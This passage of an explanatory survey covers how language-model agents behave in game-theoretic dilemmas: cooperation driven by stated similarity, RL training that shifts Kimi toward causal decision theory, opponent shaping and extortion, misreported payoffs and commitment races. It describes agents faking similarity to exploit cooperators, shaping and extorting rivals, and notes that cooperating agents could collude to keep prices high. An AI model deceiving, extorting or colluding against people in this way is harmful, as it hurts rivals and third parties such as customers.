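The researchers then added an initial stage in which they trained each network to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated networks. The networks cooperated almost fully after this stage but partly unlearned this when they began responding to each other. In the end, 26 of 28 runs reached partial cooperation, and the average payoff over all 28 was −2.77.

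### Language models told that they are similar

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested whether language models respond to information about similarity. They gave nine models the prisoner's dilemma in the table above and told each that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100.

Six of the models always defected at 0 percent similarity and always cooperated at 100 percent, switching fully to cooperation between 60 and 80 percent. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, often because it treated the other agent as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't affect. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80 percent similarity, where it did so in 70 percent of its replies, but it never cooperated at 100 percent similarity. GPT-4o, the oldest model, chose fairly randomly throughout.

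Kundu and colleagues propose a model in which the similarity score is the probability that the rival will follow if an agent changes its strategy. The score then plays the same role as d, so cooperating is the better choice when the score is above 50 percent. An agent that instead treats the score as the match rate should cooperate only when it is above 75 percent.

When the researchers raised the value of the other agent's cooperation enough to lower the threshold in their model to 20 percent, three of the models almost always cooperated once scores reached somewhere between 10 and 30 percent. This suggests that the models weighed the payoffs and weren't just responding to the word "similar".

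However, they were much worse at judging whether a score was informative. In one test, the researchers told five models that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls, which don't predict how an agent will behave. Only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly recognized this, and when the score was 100 percent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 percent of the time and Gemma about 67 percent.

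A rival could exploit this by faking a high similarity score. Suppose a fraction f of an agent's apparent twins are impostors that always defect, and the rest are exact copies. Cooperating earns 2(1 − f) on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better as long as fewer than half are impostors. But an impostor earns 3 from a cooperator, while an exact copy earns 2, so owners have a reason to turn their agents into impostors unless the similarity score would reveal the change.

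Rivals also vary in how much they cooperate. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) found a 48-fold difference between the most and least cooperative models. A model's developer explained more of the variation than its size or generation did.

Repeated play gives agents some protection because they can respond to what a partner has done, which they can't do in a single encounter with an apparent twin. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), three reasoning models cooperated 91 percent of the time with generous partners and 18 percent with partners that tried to exploit them.

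Similar agents may cooperate even if they aren't reasoning about their similarity. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (2026) found more cooperation between models whose internal representations were more alike. Cooperation between agents also isn't always good for other people. For example, two sellers can cooperate to keep prices high at their customers' expense.

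### Training Kimi on twin dilemmas

Training can change how a model reasons about its copies. The experiment in *Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* used 32 dilemmas in which the other player was another instance of the same model reading the same prompt. In one, two market stallholders decide whether to hold or slash their prices. Most of the dilemmas used the payoffs in the table above, each reduced by 1, so two cooperators got 1 each and two defectors got 0.

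At each of 70 training steps, Kimi K2.6 answered each dilemma 16 times. The experimenters scored each answer by the average points its choice would earn against the other 15. They reinforced answers that scored above the group average and discouraged those that scored below it.

This favours defection however many of the answers cooperate. If 90 percent of a large group cooperate, a cooperator averages 0.8 and a defector 1.8. Training therefore pushes the model towards having every answer defect and earn 0, although each would earn 1 if they all cooperated. The method compares two choices while holding the others' choices fixed, as a causal reasoner does.

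The training also changed Kimi's answers to questions other than the dilemmas. When the experimenters asked which decision theory is correct, Kimi was 3.4 times as likely to name causal decision theory as it had been before training. On a benchmark of 130 questions about decision theory, 24 answers changed from agreeing only with the evidential theory to agreeing only with the causal one, and two changed the other way. When asked whether cooperating in a twin prisoner's dilemma is irrational, Kimi said yes 18 times out of 20, compared with none before training.

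This shows that such training can change a model's stated views, but it doesn't show which theory is right. The experimenters also made the effect as easy to see as possible. They think developers are very unlikely to train models on dilemmas like these, and that ordinary training with several agents might push models much less strongly towards causal reasoning.

Other methods can have the opposite effect. *A game theory for foundation models shows new paths to rational cooperation* (Meulemans, Wołczyk and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents built on foundation models consistently settle into cooperation in simple social dilemmas if they plan optimally. These agents predict their own future actions along with everything else, so when they consider cooperating, they expect more cooperation from a similar partner. Kimi received no credit in training for this link between its own actions and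 its partner's.

The theory behind this approach also gives a reason to expect some similarity between agents from the start. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent that gives more weight to simpler descriptions of the world. A world whose agents resemble each other takes less information to describe, because one description can cover much of what they all do. The agent therefore begins by treating its own actions as some evidence about other agents.

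### Steering how a rival learns

An agent can also influence a rival by causing it to learn something. Most learning agents adjust their strategies as if the rival's strategy were fixed. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and colleagues introduced an alternative called Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, or LOLA. If θ₁ and θ₂ are the two agents' strategies and V₁ is the first agent's payoff, an ordinary learner changes θ₁ to increase V₁(θ₁, θ₂). A LOLA agent tries to increase

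V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂),

where Δθ₂ is the change that the rival is about to make in response to θ₁. The agent may therefore give up points now to teach the rival something useful. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of LOLA agents learned tit-for-tat, which rewards cooperation with cooperation and answers defection with defection. In repeated matching pennies, they settled on the equilibrium, so neither gained an advantage.

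But an agent can gain a large advantage if it is the only one trying to steer its rival. Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, trained two instances of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to play each other in repeated games. The ordinary learner updated its strategy after every 20 rounds. The other, called the shaper, updated only after 100 rounds and saw a running count of past results. Its training therefore rewarded it for how its play affected the rival's next few updates.

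| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies (win 1, lose −1) | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In matching pennies, the shaper won more than 99 percent of rounds. The rival had no rule that kept it choosing heads and tails with equal probability, and the shaper taught it to be predictable, so this result is consistent with the argument about private coins.

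The stag hunt results show that steering can also help both players. In that game, both do best by hunting a stag together, but hunting a hare is safer, and ordinary learners usually settled on the hare. Garcia Segura and colleagues used one small model with single-word actions, so their results don't show whether larger models are easier or harder to steer.

Their rivals weren't trying to steer anyone. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues point out that many steering methods implicitly assume this, although a rival could use the same method. When both agents try to steer each other, the outcome depends on how they trained. *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024) reports that such agents first learned to extort ordinary learners in the prisoner's dilemma, cooperating just enough to make cooperation worthwhile for the learner while keeping the larger share. When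 two extortionists met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. But agents that had trained only with others like themselves kept defecting against each other.

Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) got a similar result in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* without building in any theory of how rivals learn. Their agents played half their 100-round games against another learning agent and half against randomly generated fixed strategies, and had to work out from the play what kind of rival they faced. This taught them to adapt during a game, which made them open to extortion. Their attempts to extort each other then developed into cooperation.

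Both the variety and the uncertainty were necessary. Agents ended in mutual defection when they trained only against each other or knew from the start who their rival was.

### Misinforming your own agent

Owners of learning agents can influence a rival indirectly by giving their own agents false information. Yoav Kolumbus and Noam Nisan showed in 2022 that owners often gain by misreporting what outcomes are worth to them.

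One example is the uneven version of matching pennies that Foster uses, in the setting with the largest prize, where the matcher gets 8 for matching on heads. Suppose each owner reports its payoffs to a learning agent, and the agents play until their average choices settle at the equilibrium for the reported payoffs.

If both owners are honest, the mismatcher's agent picks heads 12.5 percent of the time, and the matcher's owner averages 1.875. If the matcher's owner instead reports the big prize as 2 rather than 8, the matcher's agent has less incentive to pick heads. The mismatcher's agent then has less reason to avoid heads and picks it half the time, which raises the matcher's owner's average to 3.

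The mismatcher's owner still averages 1.5, but can misreport too. If both owners misreport as well as they can against each other, the matcher's average falls back to 1.875 and the mismatcher's stays at 1.5, so neither gains from misreporting. In ordinary matching pennies, an owner can't gain even by being the only one to misreport, because the rival's agent still secures the value of the game.

### Races to commit first

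An owner can benefit from visibly committing its agent to a course of action, as Bob does in the trust game. But commitment is dangerous when each player wants to commit before the other, as in chicken, where two drivers head towards each other. With the payoffs Kundu and colleagues used, each driver gets 0 if both swerve and −10 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1.

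Without commitments, each driver goes straight 10 percent of the time in the symmetric equilibrium. They crash in 1 percent of games, and each driver's average payoff is −0.1.

Suppose each driver can lock its steering wheel in advance, before it can see whether the other has done so. A driver whose wheel is unlocked swerves if it sees that the other's is locked. If neither wheel is locked, the drivers play as before. If the rival locks its wheel with probability r, the expected payoffs are:

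- locking: 1 − 11r
- not locking: −0.1 − 0.9r

These are equal when r is about 0.11, and both drivers average about −0.2. The option to commit doubles the average loss and doubles the crash rate to 2 percent, although it was supposed to help a driver influence its rival.

In a 2019 forum post, Daniel Kokotajlo described this as a problem for advanced agents in general. An agent that spends longer thinking may find that its rival has already committed, so each has a reason to commit early, while it still knows little about the other. An agent could protect itself by resolving never to give way to a rival that commits first, but that is also a commitment, and two agents that both make it can still crash.

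The race is worst for deterministic copies, because if one finds a convincing reason to lock its wheel, so does the other, and both get −10. An evidential reasoner that knows it faces a copy would see this and leave its wheel unlocked. But if it does the same against an unrelated rival, the rival can lock its wheel and win. The agent therefore needs to know how similar its rival is before it decides whether to commit, and it may lose the race while finding out.
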